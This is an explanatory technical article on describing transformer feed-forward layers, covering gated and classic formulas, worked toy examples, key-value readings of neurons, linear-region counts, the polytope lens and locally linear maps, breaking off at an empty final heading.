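# Closed-form and interpretable descriptions of feed-forward layers in neural networks

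## What a feed-forward layer computes and what a description of it should add

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that alternate between attention layers and feed-forward layers. Attention layers move information between positions in a text. A feed-forward layer, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. It takes in a vector of numbers, multiplies it by matrices of trained weights with a simple nonlinear function in between, and returns a vector of the same length.

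The formula for a feed-forward layer fits on one line, and anyone who has the model's weights can evaluate it, but a person reading it does not learn what the layer does. Researchers have therefore proposed other descriptions: a division of the input space into regions where the layer is linear, linear fits around single inputs, polynomials, short equations found by a search, and sums of sparse rules. A simpler function that replaces the layer or helps explain it is called a surrogate. Many surrogates are in closed form, meaning they are explicit expressions in a fixed set of operations, which a computer can evaluate directly without a search or a training run. Judging a surrogate requires knowing what the original formula already provides and what it lacks.

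### From tokens to the layer's input

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The number of entries in that vector is the model's width. Each position then carries a vector called the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output to the stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores are converted into probabilities for the next token.

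A feed-forward layer uses the same weights at every position and does not mix information across positions (see the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026). This makes it simpler to describe, because the layer is a single fixed function from one vector to another. The rest of the text affects its output only through what attention has already added to the input vector.

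Most transformers also rescale the residual stream before a layer uses it. GPT-2 and Pythia both do this, according to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). A common method in newer models, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a trained weight. One can merge those weights into the next matrix, leaving only the division. Doubling the whole residual stream then leaves the layer's input practically unchanged. OLMo 2 rescales the layer's output instead of its input, which Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues found made training more stable (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). A formula for the layer therefore depends on where one takes its input and output to be. Below, x is the vector that enters the first weight matrix, after any normalisation, and the output is the vector that leaves the last weight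 matrix.

### The classic and the gated formula

The classic form of the layer has two matrices, the up projection and the down projection:

FF(x) = W_down · φ(W_up · x)

The up projection has one row for each hidden unit, or neuron. Multiplying it by x gives one number per neuron, which is large when x points in the direction of that neuron's row. The activation function φ acts on each number separately, and the down projection turns the results back into a vector with as many entries as x. Some models add a trained constant, called a bias, after each multiplication, but many recent ones leave it out. Without φ, the two matrices could be multiplied into one and the layer would be linear.

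Three activation functions account for most models:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z

SiLU(z) = z · σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, derived GELU as the average output of a random switch that keeps z with probability Φ(z) and otherwise sets it to zero. SiLU has the same form, with the sigmoid in place of Φ. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that SiLU, unlike ReLU, is not monotonic. As the input decreases from zero, the output falls below zero and then rises back towards it.

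| z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

The small difference between ReLU and GELU or SiLU affects how a layer can be described. A ReLU neuron is either off or exactly linear, so a network of these neurons computes a piecewise linear function, with the linear regions described in the next section. GELU and SiLU curve smoothly and give small negative values for negative inputs, where ReLU gives zero.

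Newer models mostly use a gated layer, which has a third matrix, the gate projection:

FF(x) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate · x) ⊙ W_up · x)

The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication. Each neuron now has one row in the gate projection and one in the up projection, and its activation is SiLU of the gate row's output times the up row's output. When the gate row's output z is well above zero, SiLU(z) is close to z, so the activation is approximately a product of two linear functions of x, which is a quadratic.

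Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared this design, known as SwiGLU, with the classic one, giving the gated layers a third fewer neurons to keep the number of weights equal. After 524,288 training steps, the average loss per token on held-out text was 1.677 with ReLU and 1.636 with SwiGLU. A layer that only multiplied the outputs of two linear maps, with no activation function, reached 1.648, also better than ReLU. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited the result to "divine benevolence". Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, call SwiGLU the most widely adopted gated variant and name Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it.

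### A layer small enough to work by hand

Take a gated layer with two inputs, two neurons and two outputs, and the following weights.

| | Gate row | Up row | Down column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Neuron 2 | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −2) |

Let the input be x = (2, 1). The gate rows give 1·2 + 0·1 = 2 for neuron 1 and −1·2 + 1·1 = −1 for neuron 2. SiLU turns these into 1.762 and −0.269. The up rows give 0.5·2 + 1·1 = 2 and 1·2 + 1·1 = 3. Multiplying gate by up, neuron 1 has the activation 3.523 and neuron 2 has −0.807. The output is the sum of the down columns in those proportions:

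3.523 · (1, 0) − 0.807 · (1, −2) = (2.716, 1.614)

If the layer used ReLU instead of SiLU, neuron 2's activation would be zero and the output would be (4, 0). With SiLU and the input (1, 2), both gate values are 1, neuron 2's activation is 2.193, and the output is (4.021, −4.386).

Nothing stops one from writing the whole layer out as ordinary equations:

y₁ = SiLU(x₁)·(0.5x₁ + x₂) + SiLU(x₂ − x₁)·(x₁ + x₂)

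y₂ = −2·SiLU(x₂ − x₁)·(x₁ + x₂)

These hold for every input. They involve 12 weights, some of them zero.

### How large a real layer is

For a real layer the same exercise gets out of hand. Hugging Face's *Llama 2* page, which documents the default configuration for models in the style of Llama 2 7B, lists a width of 4,096, 11,008 neurons per layer, 32 layers and no biases. OLMo 2 7B has the same dimensions. The odd-looking 11,008 follows from Shazeer's adjustment: the classic layer had four times as many neurons as the width, two-thirds of four is 8/3, and Walsh and colleagues round 8/3 of 4,096 up to a multiple of 128. Three matrices of this size hold

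3 × 4,096 × 11,008 = 135,266,304

weights, or about 135 million in one layer. At 500 numbers to a page they would fill some 270,000 pages. The 32 layers together have 4.33 billion, which is 59% of the 7.30 billion parameters that *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) gives for OLMo 2 7B. The often quoted share of two-thirds leaves out the vocabulary tables and compares the feed-forward layers with attention alone.

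Larger models have more neurons per layer, but not vastly more. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 28,672 neurons per layer for Mistral Large, a model of about 123 billion parameters, which gives 2.5 million neurons over its 88 layers. Mixture-of-experts models instead split each layer into small feed-forward networks. Qwen3 30B-A3B has 128 per layer, each with 768 neurons, and a router selects eight of these networks for each token.

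### What the formula lacks

A trained feed-forward layer is already a closed-form expression. It contains only additions, multiplications and one elementary function, and it is correct for every input by definition. However, the expression is not short and its variables are not ones that a person can name, so any proposal to "find a closed form" for the layer has to mean improving on it in these respects.

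Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has compared the weights of a network to a compiled program, which runs but can't be read directly. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note Olah wrote in 2022, calls the parameters "a finite description of a neural network, if we can somehow understand them". A line of code such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y are, and Olah argues that finding the variables is the central task. Olah also warns against expecting a short explanation of a network that does something complicated, though engineers do manage to reverse engineer very large programs.

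The toy layer above illustrates the point about variables. Its two equations are exact and short, but a reader learns nothing from them because x₁ and x₂ stand for nothing in particular. The entries of a real model's residual stream have much the same problem. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the stream, along with all the matrices that read from it or add to it, does not change the model's behaviour. The rotation would change every weight in the formula, so there is no reason to expect entry number 1,207 to mean anything. Neurons are more likely to be meaningful, because the activation function acts on each one separately and rotating them would change what the layer computes. Olah expects this to make meaningful quantities more likely to line up with single neurons, but adds that many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

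Descriptions of a layer can differ in four separate ways. A description is exact if it gives the layer's output for every input it covers, and approximate if it only comes close, in which case one has to say on which inputs and by what measure. It is global if one expression covers all inputs, and local if it holds around a single input or within a limited set. Its length is how many numbers and operations it takes to write down. Its variables are meaningful if a person can say what each one stands for without running the model.

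The trained weights describe a layer exactly and for all inputs, but the description is long and its variables have no names. "The output is always equal to its average" is global and very short, but useless. A linear map from 4,096 inputs to 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million coefficients, so even the simplest surrogate of a layer, a single matrix, is only about eight times shorter than the original. A linear fit around one input has the same number of coefficients and applies to far fewer inputs. Most methods in the literature give up one of the four properties (accuracy, coverage, brevity and named variables) to gain another, and a paper that reports success on one may not have improved the others.

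### Neurons as keys and values

An early attempt to give the layer meaningful variables starts from its own neurons. The matrix product in the classic formula is a sum with one term per neuron:

FF(x) = Σᵢ φ(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Here kᵢ is neuron i's row of the up projection and vᵢ is its column of the down projection. One can read kᵢ as a key that matches certain inputs and vᵢ as a value that the layer adds to the residual stream in proportion to the match. The inventors of the transformer pointed out this interpretation in 2017, as *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) recounts. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues asked what the keys and values of a trained model contain.

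Their model had 16 layers with 4,096 neurons each, and they sampled ten keys per layer. For each key, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that matched it most strongly and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns that recurred at least three times. The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. One key in layer 1 matched texts that ended in the word "substitutes", and one in layer 16 matched texts about television shows. Between 65% and 80% of the texts fitted at least one pattern.

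To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the model's output matrix, which gives a ranking of next tokens. In layers 1 to 10, the top-ranked token was almost never the one that followed the key's best-matching text. From layer 11 on, agreement rose to 3.5%. That is thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004%, but by this test the key and value still don't match in the great majority of neurons.

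The key-value sum is still an exact, global description of the layer, and it is the same length as before. It adds candidate names for the neurons, but the evidence for those names is partial. Keys had an average of 3.6 patterns each, so neurons do not each have a single meaning, and 25 top texts show little of what a neuron does on ordinary input. Neurons also act together: between 10% and 50% of them were active on a typical text, and in at least 68% of cases the top token of the layer's summed output was not the top token of any single value.

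The reading also applies to gated layers, with a small change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Flash Multi-Head Feed-Forward Network*, write the gate and up rows as two keys for one value. The coefficient of a value can then be clearly negative, as it was for neuron 2 in the worked example, so a match may subtract the value instead of adding it. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the neurons of five models, including the gated Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, with sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few learned features. The neurons and the autoencoders scored in a similar range on all eight metrics of a standard benchmark. However, some of the metrics are easy to score well on. On one that measures how well single features predict a property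 of the text, the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.876 and those of a randomly initialised model scored 0.837.

### Measures of fit

Papers in this area score surrogates in several ways. Let y be the layer's true output, ŷ the surrogate's output and ȳ the average of y over the data.

- The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the average of ‖y − ŷ‖² divided by the average of ‖y − ȳ‖².
- R², or explained variance, is one minus the FVU, so that a perfect surrogate scores 1 and the constant ȳ scores 0.
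- Perplexity is the exponential of a language model's average loss per token, and lower is better; Shazeer's losses of 1.677 and 1.636 correspond to perplexities of 5.35 and 5.13.
- KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t)), where t runs over all possible next tokens, P is the original model's prediction and Q the prediction with the surrogate installed.

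Ye and colleagues kept only the ten most active neurons for each token and set the rest to zero. The explained variance was 0.16 in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and 0.24 in one of Llama 3.1 8B, so ten neurons are far too few to approximate the layer. Liu and colleagues kept the 30% of neurons with the largest activations, and perplexity rose by less than 3% in most of the models they tested. But 30% of the 12,288 neurons in a layer of Qwen3 8B is still about 3,700, and the selection changes from token to token.

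The measures test different things, so it is useful to distinguish three kinds of fidelity. Reconstruction fidelity means that the surrogate matches the layer's output, as measured by FVU and R². Replacement fidelity means that the whole model makes the same predictions when the surrogate replaces the layer, which can be checked with perplexity or KL divergence. However, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq suspects that the same KL divergence corresponds to more lost structure in a stronger model. Mechanistic fidelity means that the surrogate responds to changed inputs as the layer does.

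A surrogate can match a layer on all the available data and still fail to predict what happens when one input changes. Suppose the toy layer's two inputs are equal throughout that data. Neuron 2's gate value is then always zero on this data, and the surrogate y = (1.5·x₁·SiLU(x₁), 0) has an R² of exactly 1. At the input (1, 1), the layer and the surrogate both output (1.097, 0). If x₂ alone rises to 2, the layer's output changes to (4.021, −4.386), but the surrogate's stays the same.

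## Exact description by linear regions

A classic feed-forward layer with ReLU divides the input space into regions and applies one affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) in each. The regions and their maps give the layer's exact output for every input and predict how the output changes when the input changes. Researchers first studied these regions to measure how complicated a function a network can compute, and later to interpret trained networks.

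### The map inside a region

ReLU in effect multiplies a positive number by 1 and a negative one by 0. For any one input, a matrix can therefore take the place of the activation function:

FF(x) = W_down · D(x) · W_up · x

D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. These ones and zeros are the activation pattern of x. Two inputs with the same pattern have the same D, so the layer multiplies both by the same matrix, W_down · D · W_up. If the up projection has a bias b, the layer also adds the constant W_down · D · b.

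In terms of keys and values, the matrix is the sum of vᵢkᵢᵀ over the neurons that are on. Neuron i switches on or off where kᵢ · x + bᵢ = 0. In d dimensions, the points that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions, such as a line in a plane. When an input crosses the hyperplane, the term vᵢkᵢᵀ enters or leaves the sum and all the other terms stay. The output does not jump, because the neuron's activation is zero at the boundary.

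Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, distinguish activation regions from linear regions, which other papers often mix up. An activation region is the set of all inputs with a given activation pattern, and it is always convex. A linear region is a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network computes a single affine map. The two usually coincide, but several activation regions can merge into one linear region. In a single layer this happens, for example, when a neuron's column in the down projection is zero, so switching the neuron on or off doesn't change the output.

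### Three neurons in a plane

Take a ReLU layer with two inputs, three neurons and two outputs.

| | Up row | Bias | Down column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Neuron 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 1) | −1 | (2, −1) |

Neuron 1 is on to the right of the vertical axis, neuron 2 is on above the horizontal axis, and neuron 3 is on above the slanted line through (1, 0) and (0, 1). These three lines divide the plane into seven regions: a triangle, three regions that each share a side with it, and three that each touch it only at a corner. Three neurons have eight conceivable on/off patterns, but no input turns on only neuron 3, because two negative numbers cannot add up to more than 1.

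Inside the triangle, neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 3 is off, and the layer returns its input unchanged:

y = (x₁, x₂)

Across the slanted side, all three neurons are on:

y = (3x₁ + 2x₂ − 2, −x₁ + 1)

The input (0.2, 0.3) lies in the triangle, so the output is (0.2, 0.3). The input (1, 1) lies beyond the slanted side and gives (3, 0). At (0.5, 0.5), on the boundary, both formulas give (0.5, 0.5). Each formula is easier to read than the layer because it contains no activation function. With only seven regions, all the formulas could be printed.

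### How many regions one layer has

A fourth line in the plane crosses the other three, which cut it into four pieces. Each piece splits one existing region in two, so the number of regions rises from 7 to 11. The same reasoning in higher dimensions gives a general formula. If m hyperplanes are in general position (no two parallel, no three lines of a plane through one point, and so on), they cut d-dimensional space into

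C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. The last row of the table uses the dimensions of Llama 2 7B, for an imagined ReLU layer of that size.

| Neurons | Input dimensions | Regions | Conceivable patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 11 | 16 |
| 11,008 | 4,096 | about 10^3,154 | about 10^3,314 |

For a network with one hidden layer, the formula gives the actual number of regions, not just an upper limit, provided the hyperplanes are in general position. Hanin and Rolnick point out that random weights and biases practically always meet this condition. Without biases, all hyperplanes pass through the origin and the regions become cones that extend from the origin to infinity. This has little effect on the number of regions. The three lines of the example would make six wedges instead of seven regions, and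 the large layer would lose about a quarter of its regions.

The regions cover all inputs and describe the layer exactly, but a full list of their 10^3,154 maps would be far longer than the weights and impossible to write out. Only a tiny share of the maps would ever apply, because ten trillion tokens of training text supply at most 10^13 inputs to a layer. Two of those inputs share a map only if each of the 11,008 neurons is on for both or off for both, so in a layer of this size most inputs probably have a region to themselves. Finding an input's region requires multiplying the input by the whole up projection and checking the sign of every result, which is half of the layer's computation.

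### Depth and the regions that networks actually form

Much of the literature concerns whole networks, where later layers subdivide the regions of earlier ones. In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) took the formula for one layer from a 1975 result by Zaslavsky and asked how many more regions depth can add. They describe a layer as folding its input space. For example, four ReLU neurons can compute |x₁| and |x₂|, which folds the four quadrants of the plane onto one. A boundary from the next layer that crosses this quadrant then appears in all four quadrants of the original plane. Repeated folding multiplies the regions, so their maximum number grows exponentially with depth, though it cannot exceed 2^N for N neurons in total.

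Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, give the example of two successive layers of three neurons each on a two-dimensional input, which can have at most 7 × 7 = 49 regions. A single layer of six neurons can have at most 22. Depth does not always help, because a deep network can have more regions than every shallow one with the same number of neurons only if it has more neurons than input dimensions, as Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017) found in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*.

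Networks in practice have far fewer linear regions than the exponential maximum. Hanin and Rolnick proved that in a network with random weights, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most about (T × neurons)^d / d!, where d is the input dimension and T is a constant that depends on gradient sizes and the spread of the biases. Depth does not appear in the exponent. To create many more regions, a typical neuron would have to switch on and off repeatedly as the input moves. This requires very large or very well coordinated gradients, which are unlikely at the start of training.

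The proof extends to trained networks only if the gradients stay moderate, so Hanin and Rolnick also counted the regions during training. For networks trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, they counted regions in planes through the input space. The count began near half the square of the number of neurons and changed little over 20 epochs. They then tried to produce more regions by training a network of three layers with 32 neurons each to memorise random points with random labels. The predicted count was 96²/2 = 4,608, and training never raised the count by more than a small factor.

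This result shows that deep and shallow networks with the same number of neurons have similar numbers of regions. It does not show that the regions are few enough to list, although it is sometimes read that way. The counts were small because they were taken along lines and planes, where d is 1 or 2. The formula above still holds for a single layer, and with d = 4,096 the bound is extremely large.

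*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), a companion paper by the same two researchers, reports that at the start of training, the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary shrinks in proportion to one over the number of neurons. This distance limits how far from the input a single linear map applies. As a rough calculation, suppose a normalised input has length 64, the square root of 4,096, and the rows of a bias-free layer with 11,008 neurons point in random directions. The nearest boundary is then about 0.0001 away on average. Crossing it changes only one term among thousands, so the map hardly changes, but a linear fit to samples near the input will almost always average over many regions.

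### Splines and the exact map for one input

In approximation theory, a spline is a function assembled from simple pieces. Fitting one usually means choosing both the pieces and the boundaries between them. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, showed that the boundaries in a ReLU network don't have to be chosen separately. A ReLU neuron computes max(0, k · x + b), the larger of two affine functions, and its boundary lies where the two are equal, so the slopes and offsets determine the regions. Balestriero and Baraniuk write the output of such a layer as A[x]x + B[x], where the matrix A and the vector B depend on x only through its region. For the feed-forward layer, A[x] is W_down · D(x) · W_up.

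The same notation applies to a whole image classifier. For a given image x, each class has one row of A[x], and the class score is the inner product of that row with x, plus a constant. Balestriero and Baraniuk call these rows templates. They also measure how similar two images are by comparing the regions the images fall in instead of their pixels.

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a method called OpenBox. It runs one input through the network, records which neurons are on, and multiplies the remaining weights together. This gives the exact linear classifier for that input and the inequalities that define its region. OpenBox lists only the regions that contain available data.

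Chu and colleagues tested it on small networks. One had two inputs and 22 hidden neurons in three layers, and its 20,000 training points produced 266 of the 2²² (about 4.2 million) conceivable patterns. A single layer of 22 neurons would have 254 regions in the plane, so this count fits Hanin and Rolnick's later finding. Another network, with 784 pixels as input and ten hidden neurons, learned to tell ankle boots from bags. Its 8,000 training images produced 78 of 1,024 patterns, about 100 images per pattern on average.

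The OpenBox classifiers reproduced the network's predictions exactly on 600 sampled test images per task. LIME, which fits a simple model to samples around each input, did not, and its predictions were far off on the harder task of telling coats from pullovers. For about half of the images, OpenBox gave identical explanations for the image and the one most similar to it, because both lay in the same region.

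Chu and colleagues describe the network's features for coats and pullovers as "cluttered" and possibly hard to understand, even though the explanations are exact. Retraining with weights constrained to be non-negative and sparse made the features clearer, with a test accuracy of 86.7% against 86.8% before, but this changed the network and did not explain the original one any better. The inputs were pixels, so a person could view a row of coefficients as a picture, and with ten neurons, many images shared a map. These advantages would be lost in a language model. For a feed-forward layer with a 4,096-dimensional input, OpenBox would return 16.8 million coefficients on unnamed variables, valid for perhaps one token.

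### The polytope lens

Groups of regions might be useful even if single regions are too small and too numerous. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed such groups as the basic units for interpreting networks. A polytope is a flat-sided shape, such as an activation region. There are two problems with the common assumption among interpretability researchers that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activation space, with the length of the vector indicating strength. Many directions are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and scaling a vector can change what later layers compute from it. When Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, the classifier's prediction changed to cheetah.

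They argue that neighbouring regions apply similar maps because their patterns differ in few neurons, and that a cluster of them is therefore more likely than a direction to have a single meaning. They tested three consequences of this idea on InceptionV1, an image classifier, and in part on the language model GPT-2 small.

The first prediction was that a direction with several meanings should pass through several groups of regions with one meaning each. Black and colleagues grouped tokens by their activation patterns in GPT-2 small and read examples from the groups. Most groups seemed to have one theme, such as decimal points in numbers, references to figures and tables, or spans of time. However, grouping the raw activations also worked, and nearby vectors would probably have similar meanings whether or not regions matter. The 64 directions they extracted from layer 4 with a standard factorisation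 method were also largely monosemantic. For the language model, the experiments did not show that regions are better units than directions.

A more demanding test is whether more boundaries lie between two images of different classes than between two of the same class, as they should if regions follow meaning. Black and colleagues counted the neurons that differed between two images in InceptionV1 and divided by the distance between the images' activation vectors. In the trained network, boundaries were denser between classes. The gap was small but statistically clear (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶), and it grew towards the output. An untrained network did not show it. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that networks that learned to treat paired images alike quickly came to use shared activation patterns, so their regions merged. They ended up with fewer regions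 than networks trained on labels, at comparable accuracy.

Finally, the prediction that boundaries mark how far one can scale a vector before its meaning changes held only in part. Boundaries were densest about halfway from the origin to an activation vector. Scaling the vector up crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the predicted class still changed. Black and colleagues concluded that boundaries mark at most the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning. They wrote "we're not sure" about whether the approach is worth its added complexity.

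In transformers, normalisation raises a further objection to the prediction about polysemantic directions, which requires a single direction of the residual stream to pass through several regions of one layer. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before each feed-forward layer, so a vector and its double always fall into the same region, and a single direction cannot pass through several. In the three-neuron layer without normalisation, the inputs (0.2, 0.2) and (1, 1) point the same way, but one lies inside the triangle and the other outside. RMSNorm turns both into (1, 1), which puts them in the same region.

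The objection is correct for a single layer and a single direction, but the regions still exist. They divide the surface of a sphere instead of the whole space. A real residual stream is also a sum of many directions, and adding a second direction turns the vector and can move it into another region. The argument also fails for several layers in a row, because the first layer adds the same output to a vector and to its double, so the two sums point in different directions when they reach the next layer.

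### Transformers, gates and smooth activations

The exact maps are affine in x, the input after normalisation, but not in the residual stream, because dividing a vector by its own length is not piecewise linear. Su and Liu therefore leave LayerNorm and RMSNorm out of their count of regions in transformers. They also replace the softmax in attention, which takes a weighted average over tokens, with a choice of the single best-matching token, and assume ReLU in the feed-forward layers. For this simplified model, the maximum number of regions grows like N^(L · min(H, d − 1)), where N is the length of the text, H the number of attention heads, L the number of layers and d the width. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) also finds exponential growth with depth. Both results concern the number of regions that some choice of weights could achieve, and neither paper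 counts the regions of a trained language model.

A gated layer departs from the picture even without normalisation. Suppose its gate uses ReLU. The gate rows gᵢ then divide the input space exactly as before, but inside each region the layer computes

FF(x) = Σ (gᵢ · x)(uᵢ · x) vᵢ, summed over the neurons that are on,

where uᵢ is neuron i's row of the up projection. The pieces are therefore exactly quadratic. In the gated toy layer of the previous section, both neurons are on when x₁ is positive and x₂ is larger than x₁, and with a ReLU gate the output there is

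y = (−0.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², 2x₁² − 2x₂²)

Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, suggests that these curved pieces explain why gated layers train better, a result Shazeer reported but left unexplained. In fits to a smooth function of one variable, the error of a ReLU-gated layer with n neurons fell roughly as n^(−3.1), compared with n^(−2.1) for a classic layer. The gated layer had no advantage on a housing dataset with eight inputs, and Queiruga warns that the effect may not dominate in large models. A quadratic piece is also a much longer description than a linear one. With 4,096 inputs and outputs, it has 34 billion coefficients when written out, about 250 times the number of weights in the layer.

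Most current models do not have even quadratic pieces, because they use SwiGLU, whose gate is SiLU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU. SiLU and GELU are analytic functions, so their values on any small interval determine them everywhere. A layer built from them is also analytic. If it were exactly linear or quadratic in one small region, it would be linear or quadratic for all inputs, which a trained layer is not.

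SiLU multiplies its input z by σ(z), a number between 0 and 1, whereas ReLU multiplies by either 0 or 1. Black and colleagues cite later work by Balestriero and Baraniuk that treats such numbers as the probability of being on either side of the boundary. A classic layer with SiLU still has the form W_down · D(x) · W_up · x, with σ(z) on the diagonal of D. This form is exact, but D now changes with every change in the input, so neighbouring inputs need not share a linear map.

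The pieces of a ReLU gate approximate a SwiGLU layer closely when the gate values are far from zero. At the input (1, 2), the quadratic formula above gives (5.5, −6), while the toy layer with SiLU gives (4.021, −4.386). At (10, 20), the two agree to within 0.01%. In a real layer, normalisation fixes the length of the input, so the gate values can be large only if the trained gate rows are large. If the 11,008 gate values followed a standard normal distribution, about 7,500 would lie between −1 and 1, where SiLU multiplies them by 0.27 to 0.73 and ReLU multiplies them by 0 or 1.

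## Local linear fits and what high dimension does to them

A SwiGLU layer has no region where it is exactly linear, but like any smooth function it is nearly linear close to a single input. One could therefore describe it with a different linear map for each input. Papers use "locally linear" for several such maps. One is the Jacobian, the matrix of the layer's derivatives at the input. Another comes from holding part of the layer's computation constant, and a third from a linear regression on samples around the input. In a bias-free ReLU layer, all of these give the exact map of the input's region, provided the samples stay inside it, but in a gated layer they can differ even on whether an output rises or falls.

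### The Jacobian and the frozen gate

With gate rows gᵢ, up rows uᵢ and down columns vᵢ, the gated layer is

FF(x) = Σ SiLU(gᵢ · x)(uᵢ · x) vᵢ

Both factors in each term depend on x, so the product rule gives a Jacobian with two sums:

J(x) = Σ SiLU(gᵢ · x) vᵢuᵢᵀ + Σ SiLU′(gᵢ · x)(uᵢ · x) vᵢgᵢᵀ

The left sum is the effect of x on the up values, and the right sum is its effect on the gates. Now suppose one computes the gates at an input x* and treats them as constants from then on. The layer becomes linear, with the matrix

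A(x*) = Σ SiLU(gᵢ · x*) vᵢuᵢᵀ

Freezing the gates drops the right-hand sum, but A(x*) multiplied by x* gives exactly FF(x*), because the multiplication restores the missing factor uᵢ · x*. The Jacobian does not have this property. With a ReLU gate, for example, doubling the input quadruples the output, so the Jacobian times the input is exactly twice the output.

The usual Jacobian approximation of the layer adds a constant, giving FF(x*) + J(x*)(x − x*). Like the frozen matrix, it is exact at x*. Its error grows with the square of the distance from x*, while the frozen matrix's error grows in proportion to the distance. The frozen matrix is therefore much less accurate for small steps.

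The gated toy layer from the first section, whose output at (1, 2) is (4.021, −4.386), shows the difference.

| Map at (1, 2) | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen gate, A | 1.097x₁ + 1.462x₂ | −1.462x₁ − 1.462x₂ |
| Slopes in the Jacobian, J | 0.633 for x₁, 4.245 for x₂ | 4.104 for x₁, −7.028 for x₂ |

Raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the layer's second output by 0.419. The Jacobian predicts a rise of 0.410, but the frozen matrix predicts a fall of 0.146. The frozen matrix gets the sign wrong because raising x₁ lowers neuron 2's gate.

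### Golden's equivalent linear mappings

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied freezing to entire language models. Golden held constant the gates, the divisor in RMSNorm, and the weights with which attention averages over tokens. The model is then linear in the input tokens' vectors, so its final output vector is a sum with one term per token, each a matrix multiplied by that token's vector. Standard software for computing derivatives returns these matrices when it treats the frozen factors as constants, which changes neither the model's weights nor its predictions.

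Golden checked the method on the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", using models from six families, among them Llama 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2. The largest was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The matrices reproduced the output vector with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the same token vectors gave a result far from the output. In a revised version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden used 64-bit arithmetic on models up to Qwen 3 14B and brought the error below 10⁻¹³. Computing the matrices for an eight-token prompt took about ten seconds for Llama 3.2 3B.

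To interpret the matrices, Golden split each one into pairs of an input direction and an output direction, ordered by strength (a singular value decomposition). A few pairs were much stronger than the rest. The stable rank measures this by dividing the sum of all squared strengths by the largest squared strength. Over 100 short phrases, it averaged 1.01 for the first token in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, so a single pair accounted for nearly all of the total squared strength for that token. In Qwen 3 14B, the strongest output directions from layer 25 onwards corresponded to tokens such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit", along with "only", the word the model then predicted. In early layers, the tokens were unintelligible.

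### Why exactness at one input proves little

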